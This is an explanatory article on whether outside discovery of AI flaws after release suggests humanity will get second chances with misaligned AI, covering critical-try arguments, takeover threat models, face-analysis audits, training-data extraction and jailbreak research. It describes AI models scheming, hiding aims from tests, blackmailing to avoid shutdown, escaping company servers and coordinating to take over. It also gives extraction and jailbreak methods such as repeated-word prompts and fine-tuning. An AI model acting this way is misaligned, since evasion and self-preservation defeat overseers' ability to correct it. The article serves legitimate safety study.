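# Does outside discovery of AI flaws after release show that humanity gets second chances?

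## The argument over second chances, and how outside discovery enters it

AI companies test large models in-house before releasing them, usually as chatbots or as files that anyone can download. After release, outsiders study the systems too. They have found face-analysis products that made more errors on some groups than on others, a chatbot that recited text from its training data, and models that complied with requests they were trained to refuse when the requests were oddly worded. Developers have often responded by changing the product.

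People who worry about much more powerful AI mainly fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or shows dispositions that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment is mostly survivable in today's chatbots, but some researchers expect it to end in human extinction or a permanent loss of human control if a system is far more capable than its makers. Optimists treat the history of outside discovery as a sign that humanity will get second chances, meaning opportunities to notice and correct a serious failure in an AI system before the harm becomes irrecoverable. Pessimists doubt that this history is a guide to much more powerful systems.

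People get a second chance after a failure only if they survive it, notice it, and still have a working way to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) illustrates this with Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at thinking. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants nobody to build ASI.) The engineers could not reach the probe to repair it, so they had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve its battery management. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the probe never received another update.

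### What a critical try is

The pessimists' best-known slogan comes from a list of arguments that Yudkowsky posted in June 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, has to succeed on the "first critical try" because past a certain level of intelligence a failure kills everyone. More generally, a critical try is the use of an AI system when failure would be irrecoverable, so nobody could learn from it.

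Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) examines the slogan critically. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that critical tries are everywhere. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water would die if it were poisoned, and so could not learn from the mistake. A scientist who runs a small experiment near a supervolcano is making a critical try for the whole species, if there is any chance at all that the experiment sets off an eruption. Neither case is worrying, because failure is so unlikely. The fact that nobody could learn from a failure shows how bad it would be, but not how likely it is. In the case of AI, the likelihood depends on how hard it is to give systems safe motives.

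Another question is whether people can learn enough from safer trials beforehand. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. Engineers managed it by working on lower-stakes problems that resembled the real one closely enough to make them confident. AI developers can also learn from failures that are not existential, meaning failures that neither kill humanity nor permanently ruin its prospects. For instance, they might catch an AI system attempting to seize power and study how that came about. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry about first critical tries is a belief that this kind of preparation will not work for AI. Someone can reject that belief and still accept that a critical try is coming.

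Carlsmith adds that a developer may be unable to rule out that a model is scheming (faking good behaviour to gain power later), and so may face what looks like a serious risk. That does not mean everyone will die unless the developer has worked out how to eliminate scheming, because scheming might not arise under ordinary training. In that case, any way of proceeding would have been safe. Carlsmith still thinks that going ahead without knowing would be extremely frightening.

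### Decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to define when a critical try would occur. Roughly, an AI system has this advantage if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying to. Until then, people are safe partly because AI systems are unable to do this, but afterward people's safety depends on what the systems choose.

People might not notice the change, because there may be no sharp moment when it happens. An attempted takeover succeeds with some probability, and that probability could rise gradually from one generation of systems to the next. Surviving the first critical try would not end the danger, because a developer could then build a stronger system.

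Carlsmith distinguishes four types. In a unilateral advantage, one AI agent could take over without help from any other. Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure this never happens, by keeping power widely spread and defences strong relative to any single agent. In a coordination advantage, a set of agents could take over by acting together, and they are able to coordinate. This is harder to prevent because the obvious way to hold a very capable agent in check is to have other capable agents watch it, and the whole group, watchers included, may then have enough power to take over. Denying the agents unmonitored ways to communicate might help, though Carlsmith expects that to be difficult with highly superintelligent agents.

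In the remaining types, many agents seek power without coordinating, and humans lose control through the combined effect. With a short-term correlation advantage, this would disempower humanity if it happened within a fairly short period. A war or natural disaster might tempt many systems to seek power at once, or one agent's open bid for power might prompt others to join in. With a long-term correlation advantage, separate bids for power would be enough even if they were spread over a longer period. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping from an AI company and copying itself onto servers in one country, and another doing the same elsewhere without knowing of the first. If the escapes are six months apart rather than a few days, people have time to regain full control before the next one.

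The room for second chances depends on the kind of failure. People have none if a single agent that can already win tries to, but they have several opportunities to notice and correct a slow series of unconnected escapes.

### How much can safe trials teach?

In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith describes the central difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI system only in situations where bad behaviour would be survivable. They then rely on it to behave well in situations where it has a catastrophic option, which they cannot safely test directly. People make similar leaps in ordinary life. Carlsmith, for example, is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one.

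Several things make the leap harder with advanced AI. Testers may be unable to tell whether complicated behaviour is good or bad, even in a safe setting. Fewer settings remain safe as systems become more capable, since a system that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous merely to talk to. Researchers understand little of what goes on inside current models. The system might also work against the tests, for example by behaving well under examination while hiding aims or abilities that it would show elsewhere. However, a first successful leap would be real evidence that the method works, and the resulting system could help with later ones.

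Much of the public argument has been about whether pessimists deny that safe trials teach anything. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. Researcher Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to iterate. Both remarks reappeared in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, where one participant said the real disagreement was over how much of what people learn from weaker systems transfers to the systems that matter. Yudkowsky had already allowed in his 2022 list that weaker systems would yield "all sorts of information", but he disputes that it will be enough.

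### The optimists' argument, step by step

Outside discovery could be a source of that information. No single author seems to make the whole argument from past flaws to future second chances, so the version below is a reconstruction. Different people defend different steps, and some might well reject the rest.

1. Outside researchers find flaws that developers missed.
2. The developers learn about those flaws.
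3. The developers repair them.
4. The same process will work for systems dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

*Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim that developers need outsiders. Its 34 authors have backgrounds in machine learning, software security, law and social science. A companion article by two of them, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), explains that a flaw in one model is often present in similar models from other companies. Developers put substantial effort into dealing with these shared flaws, but Longpre and Appel expect them to miss important ones and fix others more slowly without regular reports from outsiders. They are writing about current harms, such as bad mental health advice and sexual images made without consent, not about AI takeover.

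Longpre and colleagues are much less optimistic about whether developers hear about flaws. They judge that systems for reporting AI flaws lag far behind those in software security. Many researchers never report what they find, partly for fear of legal trouble, since a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. Some tell only one developer when other companies' models share the flaw. The group wants standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and company programmes that invite reports about safety as well as security. It also wants shared infrastructure for passing reports on, and Longpre and Appel propose a central office to do that work.

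For the claim that repairs follow, optimists can turn to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book uses the example of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replies that existing techniques deal with this sort of thing reasonably well. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote, and openly hostile behaviour like Sydney's was vanishingly rare. (She also agrees that nobody should expect techniques from 2023 to carry over to far more capable and autonomous systems.)

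Developers tell similar stories about problems they found themselves. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes how earlier models tended to blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, reports that fairly simple additions to the training material brought the company's measure of such behaviour down to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

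The inference from present systems to dangerous ones rests mainly on the expectation that AI will improve gradually. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) proposed releasing weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems generally smarter than humans.) In a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman similarly argued that a company could release successive snapshots of a model during a single training run, so that the public would see small improvements instead of an occasional large jump.

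According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), if powerful AI arrived in one abrupt jump, developers could only practise for it by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. If progress is continuous, the paper argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one, so releasing systems helps safety. Collier concludes that, with continuous progress, humanity will have "more than one shot at the goal".

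Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher, goes further. He left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes his view that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a new model requires capital and improves relatively slowly during training, and because progress so far has been smooth.

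Other defenders of gradual progress have reservations. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive, and in 2023 it said that the risks of continuous deployment might at some point outweigh the benefits. Leike expects safeguards to develop step by step with the models, but he describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because humans can still read and understand what the models produce. People also disagree about whether gradual progress implies repeated chances. Collier thinks the pessimists' case fails without a sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs one, as he did in an exchange over Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

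### Three replies from the pessimists

One reply is that the flaws were low-stakes. Developers could be wrong about a chatbot's manners or a classifier's error rate, and everyone would still be alive to study the failure. Yudkowsky argues that any theory of how to survive a lethal AI has to come from experiments on non-lethal AI, and that the difference between those conditions is what matters. Watching how someone handles ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

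Another reply is that outsiders found these flaws because the public already had the systems. A dangerous system might cause harm before outsiders found its flaws, or even before its release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that a capable agent that a developer uses internally for testing or work could try to sabotage further AI research, smuggle itself off the company's computers or recruit human supporters. METR adds that some of this could happen during training. If the company had kept the model secret, outsiders would not know there was anything to examine.

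The last reply is that a catastrophically misaligned system might give outsiders no chance to study it, because it could conceal its aims until it was able to win. Optimists sometimes hope for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI failure that reveals a larger danger. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website that accompanies their book, that "Superintelligences don’t give warning shots." They expect any clear but survivable disaster to come from a much less capable AI.

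### Who counts as an outsider, and what they can examine

Longpre and Appel sort evaluators by their independence from the developer. First-party evaluators work for the company, second-party evaluators work under contract to it, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it, though some cases fall in between. Here, an outside researcher is someone at a university, nonprofit or other body who studies a system without working for its developer. Contractors are a borderline case, because the company may decide what they see and what they publish. Some teams mix academics with company staff, and their discoveries are weaker evidence of what outsiders could do alone.

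The flaws outsiders can find depend heavily on their access to the model. The most common kind is query access, which lets a researcher send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as any customer can, but not see how it works or what text it learned from. A researcher who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also run it on their own machines, inspect its internal workings and alter it. Some developers publish their models' weights, while others guard them closely. Publishing weights helps researchers but makes flaws harder to correct, because a developer can update a model on its own servers for every user at once but cannot recall downloaded copies.

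One way to alter a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone with the weights can do this, and some companies sell it as a service in which the customer supplies the examples but never sees the weights. Researchers use it to find out how easily a model's behaviour changes. Attackers can use it too, so OpenAI holds that a developer who shares weights should consider how a malicious person might modify the model.

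### Patches and repairs

When a developer says it has dealt with a flaw, it may have patched it, which blocks the known way of triggering it, or repaired it, which removes the underlying weakness so that new ways of triggering it also fail. Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain the difference in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* with an old problem in web security. If a website pastes whatever visitors type straight into a database command, an attacker can enter code beginning "drop table" as a user name and make the database delete its list of users. The site's owner could patch this with a filter that rejects any input containing those words, but other inputs can have the same effect. A repair would change how the program handles input, so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command.

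Patches are usually much easier than repairs, and Nasr and colleagues observe that people faced with a working attack tend to make the smallest change that stops it. With language models, a repair may not yet be possible, because researchers often do not know why the weakness exists. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that a warning sign is of little use to people who have no idea what to do about it.

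The difference is hard to see from outside because the original attack fails after either kind of change. Outsiders can find out whether the weakness is gone only by trying new attacks, so they need access after the developer responds as well as before.

### Where the cases bear on the argument

Different cases test different parts of this dispute. Commercial face analysis in 2018 and 2019 is the most favourable to the optimists and covers the early steps of their argument. Outsiders measured errors, published them and then checked whether the companies had reduced them. ChatGPT's leaked training text and the failure of trained refusals are evidence on whether developers who respond repair flaws or only patch them. The Go-playing programs are a harder test of the same step, because their developers knew about a specific weakness in a superhuman system and set out to remove it.

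Emergent misalignment concerns a model's dispositions rather than errors or security holes. Researchers found it while looking for something else, which raises the question of how far anyone can rely on outsiders to find the next such failure. In experiments on concealment, one team trains a model to hide a goal, and other teams with different kinds of access to the model try to discover it.

The last two cases concern timing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and investigators could study the failure only after the damage had begun. When developers withhold a model from the public, the question is whether outsiders can examine it early enough for their findings to affect its release.

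## Commercial face analysis, 2018–2019: errors found, published and reduced

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold software that guesses from a photo whether a person is male or female. They called this gender classification and included it in wider face-analysis services that other businesses could build into their own products. Researchers ran the same test on the products before and after publishing the products' error rates, so the optimists have outside figures for how much each company improved.

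### The first audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined the photo collections that people used to judge face software. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one US government collection and 86.2% of another popular one. Only 4.4% of the people in the government collection were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail badly on them and still get a high overall score.

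Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations were mostly very dark-skinned or very light-skinned. They worked out each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection, or about 270 people.

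In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three products. Each got between 88% and 94% of all the faces right, but the error rates varied widely by sex and skin type. Microsoft's product mislabelled 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++ 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. None of them mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that photo quality did not fully account for these differences. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so they looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The researchers were less sure that skin colour itself was the whole cause, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the companies' training photos.

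Joy Buolamwini, at the MIT Media Lab, was an outsider, but Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies tested. This weakens the audit as an example of outside discovery less than it might, because the work needed only query access, and any customer with the same portraits could have done it.

### The second audit

The first team disclosed its results roughly the way security researchers disclose software vulnerabilities, according to *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019). It sent the paper to the three companies on December 19, 2017, with their names removed, and the *New York Times* reported the results with the companies named on February 9, 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini ran the parliamentary portraits through the new versions on August 21, 2018.

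| Product | Error on darker-skinned women, spring 2017 | Error in August 2018 | Fall in percentage points | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 | 93% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 | 88% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 | 51% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that error rates for darker-skinned women fell by "17.7–30.4%". These figures are percentage points, the earlier error rate minus the later one. IBM's fall of 17.7 points, the smallest of the three, halved its error rate. Even so, IBM's product still mislabelled about one darker-skinned woman in six, and all three products still did worst on that group.

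The companies achieved this without making their products worse for anyone else. Error across all the portraits fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, changed little.

Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had broadened its training and test photos, begun collecting new ones with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier. Better training data should also help with faces that nobody has complained about, so this sounds like a general repair. The second audit cannot fully confirm that, because it used the same portraits as the first, and new ones would have been a better test. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company, but their paper contained enough detail for someone to rebuild the collection, and IBM tested the new version of its product on a replica. Raji and Buolamwini accept that the products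 may have become good at this set of faces without improving as much on others.

IBM's replica also shows why outside measurement helped. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the guesses its software scored above 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every guess.

### The companies that the first audit had not named

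Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that had not been in the first audit. Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller company, mislabelled 22.50%. Neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Well over a year after the first tests, both products did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the products of the companies named in the first audit had done in those tests.

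This is suggestive evidence that naming companies works, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Two companies are also a very small comparison group, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its technology, and Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the first audit. Kairos's chief executive had responded to the findings in an article and seemed to take them seriously, but its product was still wrong about more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Longpre and Appel's worry about flaws that similar systems share applies here even though the report was public and the company had read it.

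Amazon disputed the result. Wood (2019) called the research "misleading" in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. According to VentureBeat, the company had found no difference in accuracy across ethnicities when it tested an updated version, and it complained that the researchers had not made clear what confidence threshold they used. A later version may well have been better, but that does not change what customers were getting in August 2018. The complaint about thresholds is stronger, since IBM's figure improved considerably when IBM excluded less confident guesses, but a customer who accepts every label the software returns will still see the higher error rate.

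### Why the companies could fix it

The errors were found and reduced largely because they were easy to see. People don't need to understand machine learning to know that software is wrong when it labels a portrait of a female member of parliament "male". The errors were also simple to measure, since each company had one percentage to bring down and outsiders could calculate the same percentage afterwards.

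The companies also knew roughly what to do. In Microsoft's account, its researcher Ece Kamar described the problem as mainly a technical challenge that called for more varied data and careful measurement. None of the companies seems to have published what the work cost, but all three released new versions within about six months of the private notice, so retraining was presumably affordable. To address the gaps the audit had exposed, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photos, but the people who had uploaded them had no chance to consent to that use.

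Public embarrassment probably helped. Raji and Buolamwini think it mattered that the first audit named several competitors at once, because each company had to worry that the others would fix the problem first. A company that responded also got a more accurate product to sell, so meeting the critics' demands served its commercial interests.

Finally, a face classifier has no aims that would lead it to resist retraining, and it processes an auditor's photo the same way as a customer's. The auditors could therefore take a low error rate in August 2018 as a real improvement on those portraits, without asking whether the product performed well because it was being tested. Pessimists expect a dangerous AI system to differ in this respect, and the face audits provide no evidence either way.

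### Time on the market, and harm

Buolamwini and Gebru do not record when the three products first went on sale, but customers could already use them all in spring 2017. The companies replaced the flawed versions between February and June 2018, so IBM's had been on the market for at least nine months and the other two for more than a year. Amazon had been marketing Rekognition to police for about two years by January 2019, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Is Amazon’s Face-Detection Service Racially Biased?* (2019).

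Both audits measured wrong guesses about photos, and neither traced an injury to a particular person. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) treats misgendering as a harm in its own right and cites earlier work in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and had no way to classify non-binary people.

The best-known harms come from a different task, facial recognition, in which software tries to identify someone. Police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a recognition system misidentified him. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* honours him with an award, but his arrest did not result from software guessing a person's sex. Wood made this distinction in Amazon's defence. ITIF, a technology think tank, also made it in its *Note to Press* (2019), complaining that critics were confusing the two tasks.

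They were right that these are separate tasks, but identification had similar problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on judging whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that improvement on one task does not necessarily carry over to another.

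### Where the disparities stand in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can now repeat the audit on two of the three products, because IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020 and Microsoft later stopped offering to guess people's sex. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) needed commercial services that still did this, and used Amazon's and one from Clarifai. The Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, has also stopped distributing the parliamentary portraits, because European privacy law now protects many of them.

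Some newer tests use general-purpose models that can answer questions about images. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) asked nine openly available models to guess the sex of people in about 2,000 photos, balanced across seven racial groups. Three were standard models, which write an answer one piece at a time, and their accuracy for women and men differed by about three percentage points or less. The other six were diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over several passes, and some of them had much larger gaps. On tightly cropped faces, one classified 92% of men correctly but only 69% of women, while another was 13 points more accurate for women. The largest gaps shrank sharply when the photos included more background. Atabuzzaman and Thomas did not split these results by race, so the results don't show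 whether darker-skinned women still fare worst.

Specialised classifiers can still fail badly too. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes a test of three of them on computer-generated faces. One, DeepFace, correctly classified at least 98.5% of the male faces but only 11.3% of the female faces that an image generator had produced as "unhappy". Results on artificial faces may be a poor guide to performance on real people.

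In face identification, race now seems to matter more than sex. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports larger gaps by ethnicity than by gender when general-purpose models compare faces. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini correctly judged whether two photos showed the same person in 90% of cases on average, but in only 80.1% for Asian women.

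The most consequential recent case involves the British police, who search about 19 million custody photos for possible suspects. The Home Office concedes in its *Summary* (2025) that, in what it calls limited circumstances, the search algorithm is more likely to return innocent people from some groups than from others. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, testers found that at one of the lower settings the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

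Police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that they learned of it in September 2024 from a review commissioned by the Home Office. Their national council told forces to require a closer match before the system returned a candidate. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. In 2018 the face-analysis companies could reduce a disparity and improve their products at the same time, but here the available fix made the tool less useful to the forces that had to adopt it.

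Officers check every match by eye, and by November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before the Home Office published the results, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). By then the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm. Independent testers had found settings at which the new algorithm showed no significant difference between groups, and the Home Office planned to try it in police work early in 2026.

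## ChatGPT's leaked training text and failed refusals: patches that left the weakness

The companies that sold face analysis could lower their error rates by retraining on more varied photos. OpenAI had no such simple fix in 2023, when researchers showed that ChatGPT could reproduce long passages of its training text, including people's contact details. OpenAI blocked the inputs they had used, but researchers soon found other ways to extract the same kind of text. Similarly, developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but outsiders find a way around the training, and after the developer blocks it, someone finds another.

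### How ChatGPT came to recite its training text

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. It mostly learns general patterns, but it also memorises some passages and can reproduce them word for word. Developers then train the model further to converse with users and refuse certain requests.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, set out to measure how much training text an outsider could recover from various models. All ten authors were independent of OpenAI, but seven were affiliated with Google DeepMind, one of its main competitors. The other three worked at universities.

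The researchers first used an existing method, giving a model short scraps of web text and checking whether its output contained copied passages. Copied passages made up only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the conversational training.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word indefinitely. It repeated the word for a while and then produced other text, some of it copied directly from its training data. Copied passages appeared about 150 times as often as before. With about $200 of queries, the team collected more than 10,000 different passages, and it estimated that someone with a larger budget could get over ten times as much. The passages included poems, code and personal information about dozens of people, and the longest exceeded 4,000 characters.

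The team was not sure why this worked, but suggested that long repetition has much the same effect as the marker that separates documents in training, making the model behave as if it were starting a new document.

Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the researchers needed another way to tell copied text from text ChatGPT had made up. They combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte archive and searched it for ChatGPT's output. They counted a passage as memorised only if it matched the archive exactly for at least 50 tokens in a row, about 38 words. News articles too recent to be in the training data had shown no overlaps of more than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and the team doubled that figure to be safe. The method probably missed a lot of copied text. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found copied text in 150 of them,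 while the archive search had found only 70.

### Why ordinary tests missed it

ChatGPT's conversational training had made the memorised text hard to extract but had not removed it. The team took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already recited and prompted it with their openings. It continued with the exact next 50 tokens in 3.5% of cases, while the related model without conversational training did so in 75%.

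A tester who used the obvious method would therefore have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised hardly any of these passages, even though it had already output all of them. Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI checked the model for privacy problems before launch. Tests on the model as it was before conversational training might well have exposed the problem, but outsiders could not run them because OpenAI had not released that version.

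Training had made ChatGPT very unlikely to recite its training text in response to ordinary prompts, and there is no reason to think it was hiding anything on purpose. Even so, this case supports the optimists less than the face audits do. Outsiders needed only query access both times, but Buolamwini and Gebru knew what they were looking for and how to measure it, whereas Nasr's team needed someone to stumble on a strange input.

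### What OpenAI blocked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr was working on something else when he noticed that ChatGPT responded oddly to repeated words. By the end of the month, his team had confirmed that some of the output was training text. The team told OpenAI on August 30, allowed the customary 90 days for a fix, and published on November 28. ChatGPT had been open to the public for more than seven months before the discovery and almost a year before publication.

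Other people had seen models recite training text without recognising it. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe a security check that Dropbox, the file-storage company where they worked, ran on its own AI products in April 2023. Dropbox found that repeated strings of characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and produce strange text, which its staff took to be made up. Several independent researchers also came across the behaviour that Nasr had noticed in early August, and they did not realise that the model was reciting training text either.

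Around the time the paper came out, OpenAI began rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times. This closely matched the finding by Nasr and colleagues that only single-token words set off the recitation. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that longer repeated phrases worked too. They got GPT-3.5, the model Nasr's team had attacked, to reproduce parts of a software manual. They also got a passage from Genesis out of GPT-4, a stronger model on which the original attack had failed. The Bible is all over the web, so this was hardly a leak of private data, but it showed that the weakness extended beyond one model.

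Breitenbach and Wood reported this to OpenAI on January 24. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, and five days later the pair saw that the company was blocking the longer phrases as well. OpenAI was quick and cooperative, and the first two steps of the optimists' argument largely worked, since outsiders found a flaw and the developer heard about it. But both filters screened only what users typed, and the model still contained the memorised text.

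*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, reports that OpenAI had patched the original attack but the general problem remained. (It also raises the count of passages recovered for $200 to 27,171.) The researchers had found a second attack, which used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to customers. A $3 fine-tuning job undid much of GPT-3.5's conversational training, and the altered model then recited training text in almost 24% of attempts. The same approach worked on GPT-4 about 20% of the time. OpenAI supported this research with free credits and early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. The researchers thought this attack would be harder to block without substantial changes to the service.

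Even after the first paper appeared, Google released a model with a mild form of the same flaw, although the company employed most of the researchers who had discovered it. The team found that Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes recited training text when it broke off from a repetitive task. This was rare, and 3,750 attempts yielded text from only 23 documents.

### Memorised books in later models

Two studies from 2026 look at whether newer models can recite whole books. The question matters in copyright lawsuits, where AI companies have argued that their models do not store copies of their training data.

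In the first, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on books they expected the models to have memorised (*Extracting books from production language models*). They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel without the researchers trying to get around their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8% of the book once the researchers got past its safeguards, at a cost of about $120. GPT-4.1 produced only 4% and stopped after the first chapter. As expected, none of the models could continue a novel that came out after they had finished training.

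These are the most striking results, but most of the team's attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers caution against ranking the companies, because they used different settings for each model.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on September 9, 2025, and three acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some systems. By then Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app. This removed one vulnerable model from ordinary use but does not show that the company had learned how to prevent the problem.

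The second study comes closer to showing what conversational training does to memorised text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three models, from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, on an ordinary creative-writing task. When they used only novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Novels by Virginia Woolf, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, but computer-generated stories did not. This suggests that fine-tuning restored access to text the models had already memorised.

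The fine-tuned models reproduced 85–90% of the words in the most affected books, but Liu and colleagues counted any run of five or more matching words, and about three quarters of the matched text in the Murakami experiment came from runs of fewer than ten. Some of the copying was still unmistakable. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced nearly 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, whereas before it had never produced a run longer than 26 words from any of the test books.

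Liu and colleagues could check their explanation on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the model's weights from before and after conversational training. Before that training, the model reproduced as much as 92% of a book by the five-word measure. Conversational training suppressed most of this recitation, lowering the results to between 10.5% and 24.5%. A modest amount of fine-tuning on Murakami then undid most of the suppression, raising the results to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

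A repair would probably have to change what the model learns. Developers could remove duplicates from the training text, since models memorise repeated passages more readily, but Nasr and colleagues found that this reduced memorisation only slightly in the models they studied. Liu and colleagues doubt that better filters or more training in refusal will solve the problem while copyrighted books remain in the training data and customers can fine-tune the models. Leaving the books out would deal with the copyright issue more thoroughly, but developers would have to train a new model.

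### Requests that models should refuse

Developers also train models to refuse requests for help with things like building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a method of getting around these refusals. Early jailbreaks often used an elaborate scenario to mislead the model. They took a lot of human ingenuity and tended to be unreliable.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for strings of text that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. The team included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and a Bosch research centre. The search needed the model's weights, so the researchers ran it on small models that anyone could download. They then tried the resulting strings on other companies' products, whose weights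 they did not have.

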